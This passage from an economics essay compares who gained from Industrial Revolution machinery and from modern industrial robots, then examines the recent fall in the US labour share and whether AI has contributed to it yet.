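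Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeated Allen's comparison with newer estimates of output and prices. Tracking labour's share requires the product wage, which measures pay against the price of what workers make. Allen used the consumption wage, which measures pay against the price of what workers buy and so reflects living standards, because annual estimates of output prices did not yet exist.

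Suppose a mill worker earns 10 shillings a week and makes 20 yards of cloth, which sells for 1 shilling a yard. Leaving aside the cost of raw cotton, the worker receives half the value of the output. A better machine doubles output to 40 yards, and competition halves the price. The week's cloth still sells for 20 shillings and the worker still gets 10, but 10 shillings now buys 20 yards instead of 10. The product wage, which is the wage measured in cloth, has doubled in line with productivity.

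The worker, however, spends 8 shillings on food and rent and 2 on cloth. The same weekly purchases now cost 9 shillings, so the consumption wage has risen by 11 per cent. If food and rent also rise in price by an eighth, the purchases cost 10 shillings again and the worker has gained nothing. The employer's money income has not risen either, and the gain has gone to people who buy a lot of cloth.

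Crafts found a similar pattern in the national data, though a less extreme one:

| 1770 = 100 | 1800 | 1830 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 114 | 125 | 154 |
| Product wage | 104 | 124 | 165 |
| Consumption wage | 109 | 114 | 149 |

By 1830 the product wage had caught up with output per worker, but the consumption wage had risen by only 14 per cent in sixty years. Crafts's division of income therefore differs considerably from Allen's. Crafts uses Allen's figures for money wages and land's share, so the differences below come from the estimates of output and prices.

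| Share of national income | 1770 | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, Allen | 57% | 56% | 50% | 44% |
| Labour, Crafts | 61% | 56% | 61% | 60% |
| Capital, Allen | 22% | 26% | 35% | 47% |
| Capital, Crafts | 17% | 26% | 24% | 31% |
| Land, both | 22% | 18% | 15% | 9% |

In Crafts's version, capital owners' share of income rose by almost exactly as much as landowners' share fell. Even in Allen's version, landowners' share fell slightly more than workers' share did. Ricardo had expected growth to enrich landlords, but real rents rose slowly while the rest of the economy expanded and the area of farmland stayed nearly fixed.

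Allen had anticipated part of the objection by using money values throughout. With older estimates of GDP, he found that labour's share fell from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. But Crafts's price data are better, and Allen's later estimates, which Crafts cites, put the share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846. It therefore seems more likely than not that labour's share changed little.

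The slow growth of living standards is harder to dispute, though its exact pace depends on the price index. Consumption wages rose by 51 per cent between 1815 and 1851 on Clark's index and by 25 per cent on Allen's. One reason for the gap is that Clark originally gave bread and flour a weight of 18.5 per cent in workers' budgets, while Allen gave them 28.5 per cent.

Part of the gap between product and consumption wages came from falling export prices. As cotton goods became cheaper, foreign customers shared the benefit, and the imports that a given quantity of British exports could buy fell by 44 per cent between 1801 and 1840. High food prices also contributed to the gap. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) attributes them to war and to tariffs on imported grain, and concludes that politicians rather than machines were to blame. That goes too far, since lower tariffs would not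 have stopped export prices from falling.

Crafts thinks any rise in living standards was a good result. Britain's population grew by 1.13 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820, and the relationship between population and wages in earlier centuries suggests that such growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

### Spinners and hand-loom weavers

Labour's steady overall share did not protect particular trades. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, follow the cotton workers. Early in the eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took over 50,000 hours of work. With Samuel Crompton's spinning machine, the mule, it took 2,000 hours in 1780, and with powered mules it took 300 by about 1795.

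Automated spinning had made yarn cheap, but people still had to weave it into cloth by hand, so weaving became the bottleneck in cloth production. Weaving was easy to learn and could be done at home, and the number of hand-loom weavers grew from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820. In the trade's best years, between 1780 and 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings in a four-day week.

Then engineers mechanised weaving too. Early power looms were hardly faster than hand looms, but by the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home. Hand-loom weavers' average pay fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830, although they were probably working longer hours. By 1850 only about 40,000 hand-loom weavers remained.

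Most of the fall in hand-loom weavers' pay came before power looms were common, so the looms cannot explain all of it. Britain had about 14,000 power looms in 1820 and at least 100,000 in 1833. The number of hand-loom weavers grew by 30 per cent between 1806 and 1820. Overcrowding in a trade that anyone could enter probably caused much of the early fall in pay, and power looms then prevented a recovery.

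By 1820 factory workers earned 25 per cent more than hand-loom weavers, yet few weavers moved to factories. One reason was that cotton factories employed only 126,000 people in total. Another, emphasised by the historian E. P. Thompson in *The Making of the English Working Class*, was that weavers at home set their own hours and worked alongside their families. They would have lost this in a factory, where the owner controlled the whole working day, and wage statistics do not measure that loss.

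The weavers' protests may also have changed David Ricardo's mind about machinery. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* saying that his opinion had changed considerably. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that he had rejected a similar argument in 1817, but then served on a parliamentary committee on poor relief at the height of the protests. The link is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

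Hand-spinners, most of them women, had lost their work earlier and left fewer records. Acemoglu and Johnson cite historians who thought that they soon found work in weaving. Schneider, in *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, estimates that spinning employed up to 20 per cent of women and children around 1770. According to the Financial Times' *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, however, he found that many displaced women could get only seasonal farm work and that some had no work at all. Nobody surveyed employment at the time, so the number left unemployed is unknown.

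### Why wages rose later

Consumption wages grew by 0.15 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830 and by 1.01 per cent between 1830 and 1860. Crafts's figures suggest that wages grew faster because growth in output per worker tripled, from 0.31 to 0.92 per cent a year. The famous inventions had been slow to spread. All the steam engines in Britain in 1830 produced about 165,000 horsepower, and steam added only 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, compared with 0.41 between 1850 and 1870.

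This is compatible with Allen's explanation that capital finally caught up with technology. In Crafts's accounts, the growth rate of the capital stock rose from 1.7 to 2.9 per cent a year after 1830.

Acemoglu and Johnson stress the new tasks that people took on in railways, engineering, repair and clerical work. They date the spread of these tasks mainly to after 1850, too late to explain the first rise in wages. But some new kinds of work appeared earlier. Crafts notes that the lower middle class grew from 8.6 per cent of families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846.

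Cheaper food is a less convincing explanation for the upturn in wages, although Parliament repealed the grain tariffs in 1846 and cheap American grain arrived after 1870. Product and consumption wages grew at almost the same rate between 1830 and 1860, so the upturn did not require food prices to fall relative to other prices. Allen's model produces rising wages after 1870 even without grain imports, but it fits that period less well.

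Acemoglu and Johnson also point to political power. Fewer than 10 per cent of British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. But wages began to rise decades before most working men could vote, so the vote cannot have started the increase. The vote could have helped after 1860, when, by Allen's figures, wages grew faster than output per worker. Trade unions also gained strength in that period, and the evidence does not separate their effect from that of the vote.

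Schooling is the weakest explanation. Allen reports little increase in literacy or school attendance before 1860. If employers had wanted more educated workers, skilled pay should have risen relative to unskilled pay, but building craftsmen's pay stayed at about one and a half times that of their helpers from the 1800s to the 1850s.

### The pause in the argument about AI

Commentators on both sides of the AI debate have used this history. Roytburg (2026), in *Why your boss loves AI and you hate it*, suggested that the pause might be happening again, and cited Bank of America economists who saw American profits gaining on wages. Kishtainy (2025), in the IMF magazine article *A New Industrial Revolution?*, drew on Allen's figures and the weavers' story to argue that governments should help steer the technology. James Pethokoukis, usually an optimist about technology, warned in the *Washington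 Post* in August 2025 that a similar delay could lead politicians to slow AI down.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, replied to Pethokoukis in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, which relies on the findings that labour's share changed little and that productivity grew slowly. It also dismisses the idea of a pause because of its association with Engels, though Allen coined the phrase "Engels' pause" in 2009. The Economist likewise uses Crafts's work, and adds that no technology has ever spread fast enough to leave large numbers of people unemployed for long. Schneider's evidence on hand-spinners seriously challenges that claim.

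Crafts's result removes the best-known example of machines cutting labour's share, but it does not show that faster automation would be harmless. Output per worker rose by about 10 per cent between 1800 and 1830. In the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario, AI raises GDP by nearly as much within a few years. At that pace, workers such as translators may have to retrain in mid-career, whereas in the 1820s a weaver's child could look for different work. Governments can also respond faster today than Britain could in 1820, when it had no modern welfare state.

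The evidence on prices applies more easily today, because housing and food still take up much of workers' budgets. The weavers' experience is also a reason to be cautious about jobs that boom because AI has automated the step before them.

The end of the pause is a weaker precedent for AI. *恩格斯停顿会重演吗？* ("Will the Engels pause recur?", 2026), an essay on the Chinese financial news site Caixin, notes that modern capital markets can finance new equipment much faster than nineteenth-century mill owners could. But it points out that the machines in Allen's model needed workers, so accumulating machines eventually raised wages. AI can replace workers as well as assist them, and in the care home example, extra compute stopped raising the carer's wage once machines could do both tasks.

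## Industrial robots since the 1990s

Surviving records from the age of the power loom are too patchy to settle who gained from it. Industrial robots are easier to study, because customs offices record them under their own product code and the International Federation of Robotics surveys nearly every supplier each year. An industrial robot works without an operator, and engineers can reprogram it for manual tasks such as welding, painting and packing. The United States had 35 robots for every 10,000 industrial workers in 1993 and 255 in 2020.

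Firms that buy robots usually employ more people afterwards, but American regions whose industries use many robots lose jobs. Both can be true because a firm that adds jobs may take business from rivals, which then shrink.

### Firms that buy robots

In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) linked Dutch customs and tax records for 2009 to 2020. Only 218 of about 47,000 industrial firms imported robots in any quantity, but they employed almost 7 per cent of the workers. Compared with firms of similar initial size and productivity in the same industry, adopters raised output by 15 per cent and hours worked by 4 per cent, while their labour share fell by 4.6 percentage points.

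Suppose an adopter starts with €100 million of value added and pays 60 per cent of it to its staff. On these estimates, value added rises to €114.9 million and the labour share falls to 55.4 per cent, so staff receive €63.7 million. Their gain of €3.7 million is about a quarter of the extra value added, and it comes mostly from an increase in total hours worked. The other €11.2 million goes to the owners and lenders, who also have to pay for the robots.

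French factories show a similar split. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, compared 598 manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015 with about 55,000 that did not. Adopters' value added grew by about 20 per cent more and their employment by 11 per cent more, while their labour share fell by 4.3 percentage points. Value added per hour rose by nearly 10 per cent but hourly pay by less than 1 per cent, and that pay rise disappears when larger firms are given more weight. When a firm becomes more productive for other reasons, such as a new patent, pay typically rises by about 0.35 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra output per worker, compared with about 0.1 per cent with robots. Kim (2025), in *Robots, Labor Income Share and Labor Productivity*, also found higher productivity and a lower labour share, both in Korean firms and in industry data from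 several countries.

The main doubt about these comparisons is whether robots caused the growth. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, followed French manufacturers from 1994 to 2013 and found that firms that later adopted robots had outgrown other firms for five years before importing their first one. Their lead in employment shrank afterwards. Strong demand may lead a firm to hire people and buy robots at the same time, in which case the demand created the jobs.

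To get round this, Bonfiglioli and colleagues measured each firm's exposure to robots using the jobs its staff did in 1994 and how common robots were in its industry. More exposed firms became more productive per worker but lost jobs. The average maker of car parts, for example, lost 0.3 per cent of its jobs a year relative to the average winemaker.

A weakness of this result is that the estimated job loss is just as large among firms that never imported a robot. Bonfiglioli and colleagues treat this as reassuring, because customs data miss robots bought from French suppliers. But it could also mean that their measure of exposure to robots captures some other disadvantage of these firms. When they measured exposure with American robot data instead, the job loss was no longer statistically significant.

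### Rivals at home and abroad

A firm that cuts its costs can take customers from its competitors. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found that when robot adopters' share of a French firm's markets was 10 percentage points higher, the firm's employment fell by 2.5 per cent, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 4.6. At the average level of adoption in French industry, adopters' growth added 0.7 per cent to employment and their rivals' losses subtracted 3.9 per cent, for a net fall of 3.2 per cent. The study compares firms in the same main industry that sell different amounts in other markets, so its estimate could include the effects of other problems in those markets.

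Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2020), in *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, reached the opposite conclusion about French industries. To isolate the effect of automation, they used the fact that factories tend to keep buying from the same foreign machine-makers. When a supplier becomes more productive, its customers can automate more cheaply for reasons unrelated to their own sales. A firm that increased its automation by 10 per cent employed about 3.7 per cent more people. Its competitors employed fewer, but total employment in the industry rose.

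This is partly because some of the rivals were abroad. In French industries facing strong import competition, investment in machinery was associated with more jobs. In more sheltered industries it had no significant effect on employment, presumably because the investing firms gained jobs at the expense of other French firms.

Aghion and colleagues also counted many kinds of machinery, including conveyors and machine tools, which may need more people to run them than robots do. When Bonfiglioli and colleagues widened their own definition to include other lifting and welding equipment, the job losses they had found were no longer significant. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they appear to. One risk with the Aghion method is that customers of fast-improving suppliers might have grown faster anyway.

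### Workers whose tasks robots can do

Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen also used the Dutch records to follow individual workers. They defined the workers whose tasks robots can do in three ways, and compared each group with everyone else at the same firms.

| Change in hourly pay after the employer adopts robots | Comparing workers of similar age and background | Following the same worker over time |
|---|---|---|
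| Blue-collar workers with routine tasks | −5.3% | −0.8% |
| Their colleagues | +3.5% | +1.5% |
| Workers in occupations that robots can replace | −5.9% | −1.4% |
| Their colleagues | +3.3% | +1.4% |
| Workers with at most ten years of schooling | −6.7% | −1.3% |
| Their colleagues | +5.0% | +1.8% |

The right-hand column is more reliable because, even before they bought robots, future adopters employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots could not do, which exaggerates the gap in the middle column. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen say that following the same worker roughly halves the effects. For workers whose tasks robots can do, however, the losses shrink by about four fifths, and none of the three remaining losses is statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence that the two groups' pay diverged is firmer. Within the same firm and year, the pay of workers exposed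 to automation fell by 2.3 to 3.4 per cent relative to that of their colleagues.

Their hours also fell by about 3 per cent, compared with 1 to 1.5 per cent for their colleagues. Few people lost their jobs, which Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen attribute partly to strict Dutch rules on dismissal. Hours fell for both groups even though adopters' total hours rose by 4 per cent, because the firm's total includes new recruits, while the estimates for individuals cover only people who already worked there.

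These workers may do worse later on. The most detailed analysis of timing follows pay for only one year after adoption. It also cannot rule out that firms reorganised in other ways when they bought robots, and pay began to change a year before the robots arrived.

Robot adoption also affected workers at competing firms. In industries where adopters had a larger share of sales, non-adopting firms paid more to staff whose work robots could not do, probably because adopters were trying to hire the same people. A typical difference in competitors' adoption (one standard deviation) raised these workers' pay by about 3 per cent and reduced the incomes of workers whose tasks robots can do by about 4.6 per cent relative to their colleagues'. To separate the effect of robots from other changes in the industry, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen used earlier robot adoption in South Korea and Taiwan. They could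 identify competitors only by industry, not by product, so some of the firms they counted as competitors may not have sold competing products.

### Works councils in Germany

Labour law can change who bears the losses from automation. In Germany, employees at a workplace with at least five permanent staff may elect a works council, which can veto a dismissal unless a labour court overrules it. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, studied about 17,700 production workers at 718 plants, some of which bought their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They paired each worker at an adopting plant with a similar worker at a plant without robots. In each pair, either both workers' plants had a council or neither did.

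About 12 per cent of production workers left their plant within three years. Workers at robot-adopting plants with a works council were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay than the workers they were paired with. At plants without a council, adopting robots did not make workers more likely to stay, and their chance of having a job anywhere fell by about 1 percentage point, or about 3 points for those aged 55 and over.

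Works councils cannot negotiate wages directly, but they can resist moving someone to a lower pay grade. Schlenker says in ZEW's *Technologisation* that robots cut the pay of blue-collar workers in easily automated jobs by about 3.5 per cent and that the councils prevent this. In a shorter article, Findeisen and colleagues add that councils limit the earnings gains of staff outside production.

This protection puts people outside the plant at some disadvantage. Adopters with councils hired fewer newcomers, while their total employment changed by about as much as that of adopters without councils. Councils made a difference mainly where there were many job seekers for each vacancy, because employers already had good reason to keep their staff where workers were scarce.

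Before robots were introduced, the share of staff who received training was 5 percentage points higher at plants with works councils than at other adopters. The gap grew to 14.5 points while the robots were being installed. Value added per worker was 12 per cent higher at plants with councils before the robots came and about 30 per cent higher afterwards. Findeisen and colleagues call these plant-level figures descriptive, because plants with councils differ in many ways from those without. The evidence on retention is stronger, but it too assumes that the robots did not coincide with other changes that affected the two kinds of plant differently.

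### Industries and leading firms

Industry-level data cover both the firms that adopt robots and the competitors they displace. Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries across countries. According to a summary by Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, they found that robots raised productivity and lowered the labour share but reduced employment only among unskilled workers. Such comparisons miss displaced workers who find jobs in other industries, and industries that adopt robots quickly may differ from slower adopters in other ways.

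In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo made a similar comparison of 19 American industries. Between 1992 and 2007, each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with a labour share 0.8 percentage points lower, but also with faster growth in value added. American manufacturing added about seven robots per thousand workers over nearly the same period, which would imply a fall of more than 5 points in its labour share. They treat the pattern as mostly descriptive.

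Higher markups can also lower the labour share. Südekum, Stiebale and Woessner (2020), in *Robots and the Rise of European Superstar Firms*, looked for this effect in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Finland and Sweden between 2004 and 2013. Where an industry's stock of robots grew, productivity rose in the fifth of firms that were already the most productive and did not change significantly in the rest. Markups rose among the 10 per cent of firms where they were already highest and fell among firms in the middle and at the bottom. Profits followed the same pattern. The robot data covered only whole industries, so Südekum and colleagues could not check whether the firms whose markups rose had bought robots.

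They conclude that robots lowered the labour share partly by moving sales to firms that already paid little of their income to labour, as in the superstar account. The French data, which do identify the firms that bought robots, suggest a different route. Between 2010 and 2015, labour's share of value added in French manufacturing fell by 0.9 percentage points, although it rose in the average firm. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo attribute most of the difference to robot adopters, which were large and started with about the same labour share as other firms but then reduced it. French exporters that adopted robots also lowered their export prices, which suggests that they passed on at least some of the savings.

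### American regions

When robots displace workers, the shops and builders those workers used to pay can also lose business. To include these effects, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. They treated a zone as more exposed to robots if in 1970 it had specialised in industries where European factories later installed many of them. They used European figures to avoid the misleading result that could arise if, for example, an American industry had automated because it was already in trouble.

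One more robot per thousand workers, about the national increase between 1993 and 2007, lowered the share of people with a job by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 per cent, relative to a zone with no exposure. That is about six jobs lost per robot, including jobs in local services. About three quarters of the extra people without work stopped looking for it.

The main doubt about these estimates is whether something else caused the job losses in the same places. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that zones exposed to robots had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread quickly. The job losses remained when they left out the most exposed zones, including Detroit, and when they adjusted for Chinese imports. Adjusting for the decline of textiles, paper and printing, which used few robots and were shrinking for other reasons, matters more. Without it, the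 estimated effect on employment is about 30 per cent smaller.

Robots had different effects in other countries. In Germany, Dauth and others found that new jobs in other sectors offset job losses in manufacturing, as Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen report. In Japan, Adachi and others found that robots increased employment, according to Findeisen and colleagues.

### Gains that the comparisons miss

Comparisons between regions cannot detect a fall in prices that reaches every region. Suppose robots cut wages by 1 per cent in a car-making town and leave them unchanged in a farming town, while the goods that both towns buy become 1.5 per cent cheaper. A researcher who compares the towns will find a 1 per cent loss in wages, although real wages have risen by about 0.5 per cent in the car-making town and 1.5 per cent in the farming town. This may matter in practice, since Aghion and colleagues found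 that French investment in machinery lowered consumer prices. Some of the benefit from cheaper exports, however, goes to customers abroad, as it did with British cotton.

Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between regions to add the missing gains from cheaper goods and from capital income. This roughly halved the estimated losses, to 0.2 percentage points of employment (3.3 jobs per robot) and 0.42 per cent of wages. The national figures therefore depend on the model as well as the data.

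The estimate of a 3.2 per cent net job loss in French industries is similarly incomplete because Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo did not count the jobs that the productivity effect creates in other industries. Comparisons between firms or towns would also miss any harm to wages from a higher cost of capital across the whole economy.

Factory owners often live elsewhere. A Michigan plant that uses robots may pay dividends to a retired teacher in Florida or a pension fund in Norway, so local incomes can fall even if the plant's total income rises. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, households across the United States share the extra capital income, but actual shareholdings are much less evenly spread. None of these researchers traced the extra profits of firms that adopted robots to the people who received them.

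## The falling labour share in the United States and the first years of AI

Unlike comparisons between firms or towns, national accounts include everyone's pay and the income of owners wherever in the country they live. In the official American figures, labour's share of business income has fallen by about 11 percentage points since 2000, mostly before generative AI existed.

### The official record

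The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes labour's share of output in the nonfarm business sector every quarter. The table combines its latest release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026), with earlier figures from *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026), *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) and S&P Global (2026).

| Period | Labour share |
|---|---|
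| Fourth quarter of 1960, the peak | 66.2% |
| Average of the 1980s | 62.4% |
| Average of the 1990s | 61.7% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| Average since 2020 | 55.5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

The last figure is the lowest since the series began in 1947, but figures for single quarters are unreliable. BLS reported a record low in January 2026 and later revised it upwards, as it confirmed to Talking Points Memo (*U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity*). The fall from 52.8 to 52.7 per cent is too small to be meaningful, but the fall since 2000 is far larger than any plausible revision.

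Real hourly pay still rose by 0.7 per cent over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, but output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent. If consumer prices and output prices rose at the same rate, labour's share fell by about 0.9 percentage points over that period.

Profits grew much faster. Crosby reports that corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion at an annual rate, or 9 per cent, in the second quarter of 2026. Over the year to the third quarter, non-financial corporations' profit per unit of output rose by 18.7 per cent, while their labour cost per unit fell by 0.8 per cent.

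Jared Bernstein, an economist who worked in the Biden administration, quotes figures in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* showing that real hourly wages have risen by 3 per cent since the end of 2019 and real profits by 50 per cent. This compares hourly pay with total profits, so it leaves out growth in hours worked. Hours have grown by about 0.4 per cent a year, so total real wages have risen by roughly 6 per cent, still far less than profits.

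Axios calculates that returning labour to its 1980 share of income would add $2 trillion a year to pay, or $12,000 for each employed American. This assumes the economy would have produced just as much if the share had not fallen. If automation caused the fall, output would probably have been smaller without it.

### How much of the fall is accounting

The main sceptical case is *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income* (Long, 2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. Long argues that shareholders do not necessarily gain when wages take a smaller share of income. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries rose by 68 per cent, rental income by 92 per cent and taxes on production by 87 per cent. After-tax corporate profits rose by 113 per cent, but companies kept most of the increase, and dividends and interest payments rose by only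 52 per cent.

Comparing growth rates hides how much larger profits are than the other categories. Long cites corporate profits of 12.4 per cent of GDP, or about $4 trillion a year. If profits had grown only as fast as wages since 2015, they would be about $850 billion lower. By the same calculation, using 2024 amounts, rental income would be about $120 billion lower and taxes on production about $200 billion lower. Relative to wages, profits therefore gained more than twice as much as rental income and taxes on production combined.

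Retained profits also belong to shareholders, whose companies become more valuable when they reinvest. Karabarbounis makes this point about investment in general, arguing that owners who reinvest are only postponing consumption. But Long is right that reinvested profits can benefit workers later by raising productivity.

An earlier article, *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (Long, 2026), used a different series, in which labour's share stayed largely between 57 and 64 per cent from the 1950s to 2023. The share was 57 per cent in 2023, at the bottom of that range. Karabarbounis estimates that the American share fell by around 7 points between the Second World War and 2022, and the series Long used is consistent with a decline of about that size.

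A stronger reason to doubt the official figures is that business owners can lower their tax bills by reporting pay as profit. According to Bernstein, the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share to this. Most of the missing pay is in professional services, finance and health care.

If the same fraction applied to the official series, about 7.5 points of its 11-point fall would remain. The official series also covers the self-employed, and BLS's rule counts a smaller part of their income as labour income than it did in 2004. If that part had stayed the same, the 2024 labour share would have been roughly 1.5 points higher. This adjustment overlaps with Zidar and Zwick's correction because some owners turned their corporations into partnerships, so the two cannot simply be added.

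More expensive homes cannot account for much of the fall in the labour share from 63.9 to 52.7 per cent, because the BLS series leaves out the housing services that owner-occupiers provide to themselves. Housing does matter a great deal to Piketty's argument about wealth, since Rognlie found that capital's share of net income in rich countries had risen since 1948 only because of housing.

How statisticians count software could matter more. Suppose a bank pays programmers $10 million to write software for its own use. American statisticians count this as investment, which adds $10 million to the bank's measured output and to capital income without changing anyone's pay. If they counted it as a running cost, like electricity, it would add nothing to measured output. As firms spend more on software and research, counting that spending as investment lowers the measured labour share.

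Some economists therefore prefer to leave investment out of income. Karabarbounis considers an economy that produces $100 of output, pays workers $60 and invests $20. Labour's share is 60 per cent on the usual measure and 75 per cent without investment. If firms cut investment to $10 and paid out the difference as dividends, the second measure would fall to 67 per cent, even though production and pay had not changed. His objection seems right for anyone trying to learn how technology divides income, because software earns a return for its owner. It is less clear whether the accounts correctly value software that firms make for themselves.

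Published totals allow a rough check of how much depreciation contributed to the fall in the labour share. In Karabarbounis's figures for 2019, employees' pay was 53 per cent of GDP and 62.6 per cent of national income, which excludes depreciation. The corresponding Federal Reserve figures for 2024 are 51 and 62 per cent. Pay therefore fell by about two points as a share of GDP but by less than one point as a share of national income. Revisions between the two sets of figures could affect the result, but a good part of what workers seemed to lose in those five years went to replacing equipment that wore out or became obsolete, and did not make the owners richer.

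Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in a November 2026 speech that changes in how statisticians assign income explain part of the fall in the labour share, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). He added that a downward trend remains after adjusting for those changes, which is a fair reading of the evidence.

### Too many explanations

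Grossman and Oberfield (2021), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, reviewed research that attributes the decline in the labour share to technology, trade, market power, bargaining power and the changing workforce. They concluded that the effects estimated in these studies add up to many times the actual decline.

Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed about half of the global decline in the labour share to cheaper investment goods. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin estimated in 2013 that imports could account for 3.3 of the 3.9 percentage points by which American payrolls had fallen as a share of income over the previous 25 years. With the third that Zidar and Zwick attribute to tax-driven reporting, these estimates add up to nearly 170 per cent, before counting robots, superstar firms or unions. They cover different countries and periods, but they clearly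 overlap.

Much of the evidence on why labour's share fell comes from comparing industries. Suppose furniture makers faced more imports than other manufacturers, bought more machines and merged into fewer firms. Three researchers could each find that labour's share fell further in industries like furniture, and each could attribute the whole difference to a different cause. Even a correct comparison shows only how much further the share fell in one industry than in another. If customers shift their spending towards industries that employ more people, the national fall will be smaller than the industry estimates imply.

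Automation is the explanation with the most evidence. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks appeared as fast as old ones were automated until 1987, but only half as fast over the next thirty years. This fits a labour share that was stable and then fell, though the timing matches only loosely, because the share was still 63.9 per cent in 2000.

Neiman and Karabarbounis have joint evidence on cheaper computers. Neiman adds that labour's share fell in Germany and Japan, where unions or labour laws were strong, and in China and India. Karabarbounis also favours technology as the explanation, but notes that this is not necessarily the majority view among economists.

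Trade has difficulty explaining why labour's share fell in both the United States and China. When an American firm moves its most labour-intensive work to China, the work left at home uses more machinery, so labour's share in America falls. By the same logic, the share should rise in China, which receives the labour-intensive work. Trade may still have contributed to the American decline, since the work that moved could have been labour-intensive by American standards but not by Chinese ones.

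The effect of rising concentration is harder to separate from that of technology, because superstar firms may have grown by using computers better than their rivals. Neiman warns that breaking up large companies would not restore labour's share if technology is the main cause.

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, points out that typical workers' pay has grown more slowly than productivity since 1979. Weaker unions are a plausible reason, but they fit the timing of the fall in labour's share less well, because union membership had already dropped sharply by 2000, when labour's share was still close to its postwar average. Much of the gap between typical pay and productivity in the 1980s and 1990s reflected higher pay for the best-paid workers, which also counts as labour income. Weak bargaining power may have mattered more after 2000, since employers who automated or moved work abroad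 faced less resistance than they would have in 1960.

### Since the pandemic

*The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2026) compares the latest fall in labour's share with earlier business cycles. Before 2000, the share usually rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again later as firms competed for workers. After the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09 it fell more steeply and did not recover. Since 2020 it has looked more like the older pattern, rising sharply, then falling modestly and levelling off.

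They also found that the falls in the labour share after all three recent downturns happened within industries. Shifts of output from sectors such as health care to ones that employ fewer people contributed almost nothing. But their method uses only fourteen broad sectors, so it counts a shift from a small shop to Amazon as a change within retail. The result is therefore compatible with the superstar account.

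They saw little evidence that this decline would differ from earlier ones. That view looked reasonable in June, when labour's share was 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic level, but it looks less reassuring now that the share has fallen further while unemployment was low. Barr called the fall over the past year particularly steep.

*Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026), a Boston Fed paper by Vaishali Garga and Giovanni Olivei, finds that the fall in the labour share since 2019 has been spread broadly across industries. It finds a role for technological change but only limited evidence that market power rose on its own. Garga and Olivei leave open the possibility that technology itself gave some firms more market power, in which case the two would not be rival explanations.

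### Has AI moved the share yet?

Most of the decline happened before AI could have caused it. The New York Fed's comparison implies a labour share of around 55.5 per cent just before the pandemic, so about eight of the eleven percentage points of the decline had happened almost three years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Phillips quotes Michael Feroli of JPMorgan, who finds that the return on corporate capital shifted to a higher level after the pandemic, which is also too early for AI to be the cause.

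Gregory Daco of EY-Parthenon argues that the 2026 figures do not show AI's effects either. In an interview with Roytburg, he attributed recent productivity growth to a decade of ordinary automation, investment and cautious hiring. He thinks AI has so far mainly increased concentration. Compensation grew at an annual rate of 2.6 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, but oil-driven inflation left it flat or slightly lower in real terms.

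Oil could also have lowered the labour share directly. The value added by mining, which includes oil and gas, rose by $139 billion in early 2026. If customers paid for all of this rise through higher prices and none of it went to workers, labour's share of business income would fall by about 0.3 points. The share fell by 0.9 points between the first and second quarters, so oil could explain a meaningful part of the drop, though some of the effect would have come earlier.

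Evidence of AI's effect on jobs is mixed. In November, Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far and even some evidence that AI was adding jobs, as Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports. Barr also saw signs that AI was replacing some younger, less experienced workers. Job creation alone is a poor guide to AI's effect. Barr (2026) noted in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that almost no net jobs were created in 2025, but that the labour force had barely grown either.

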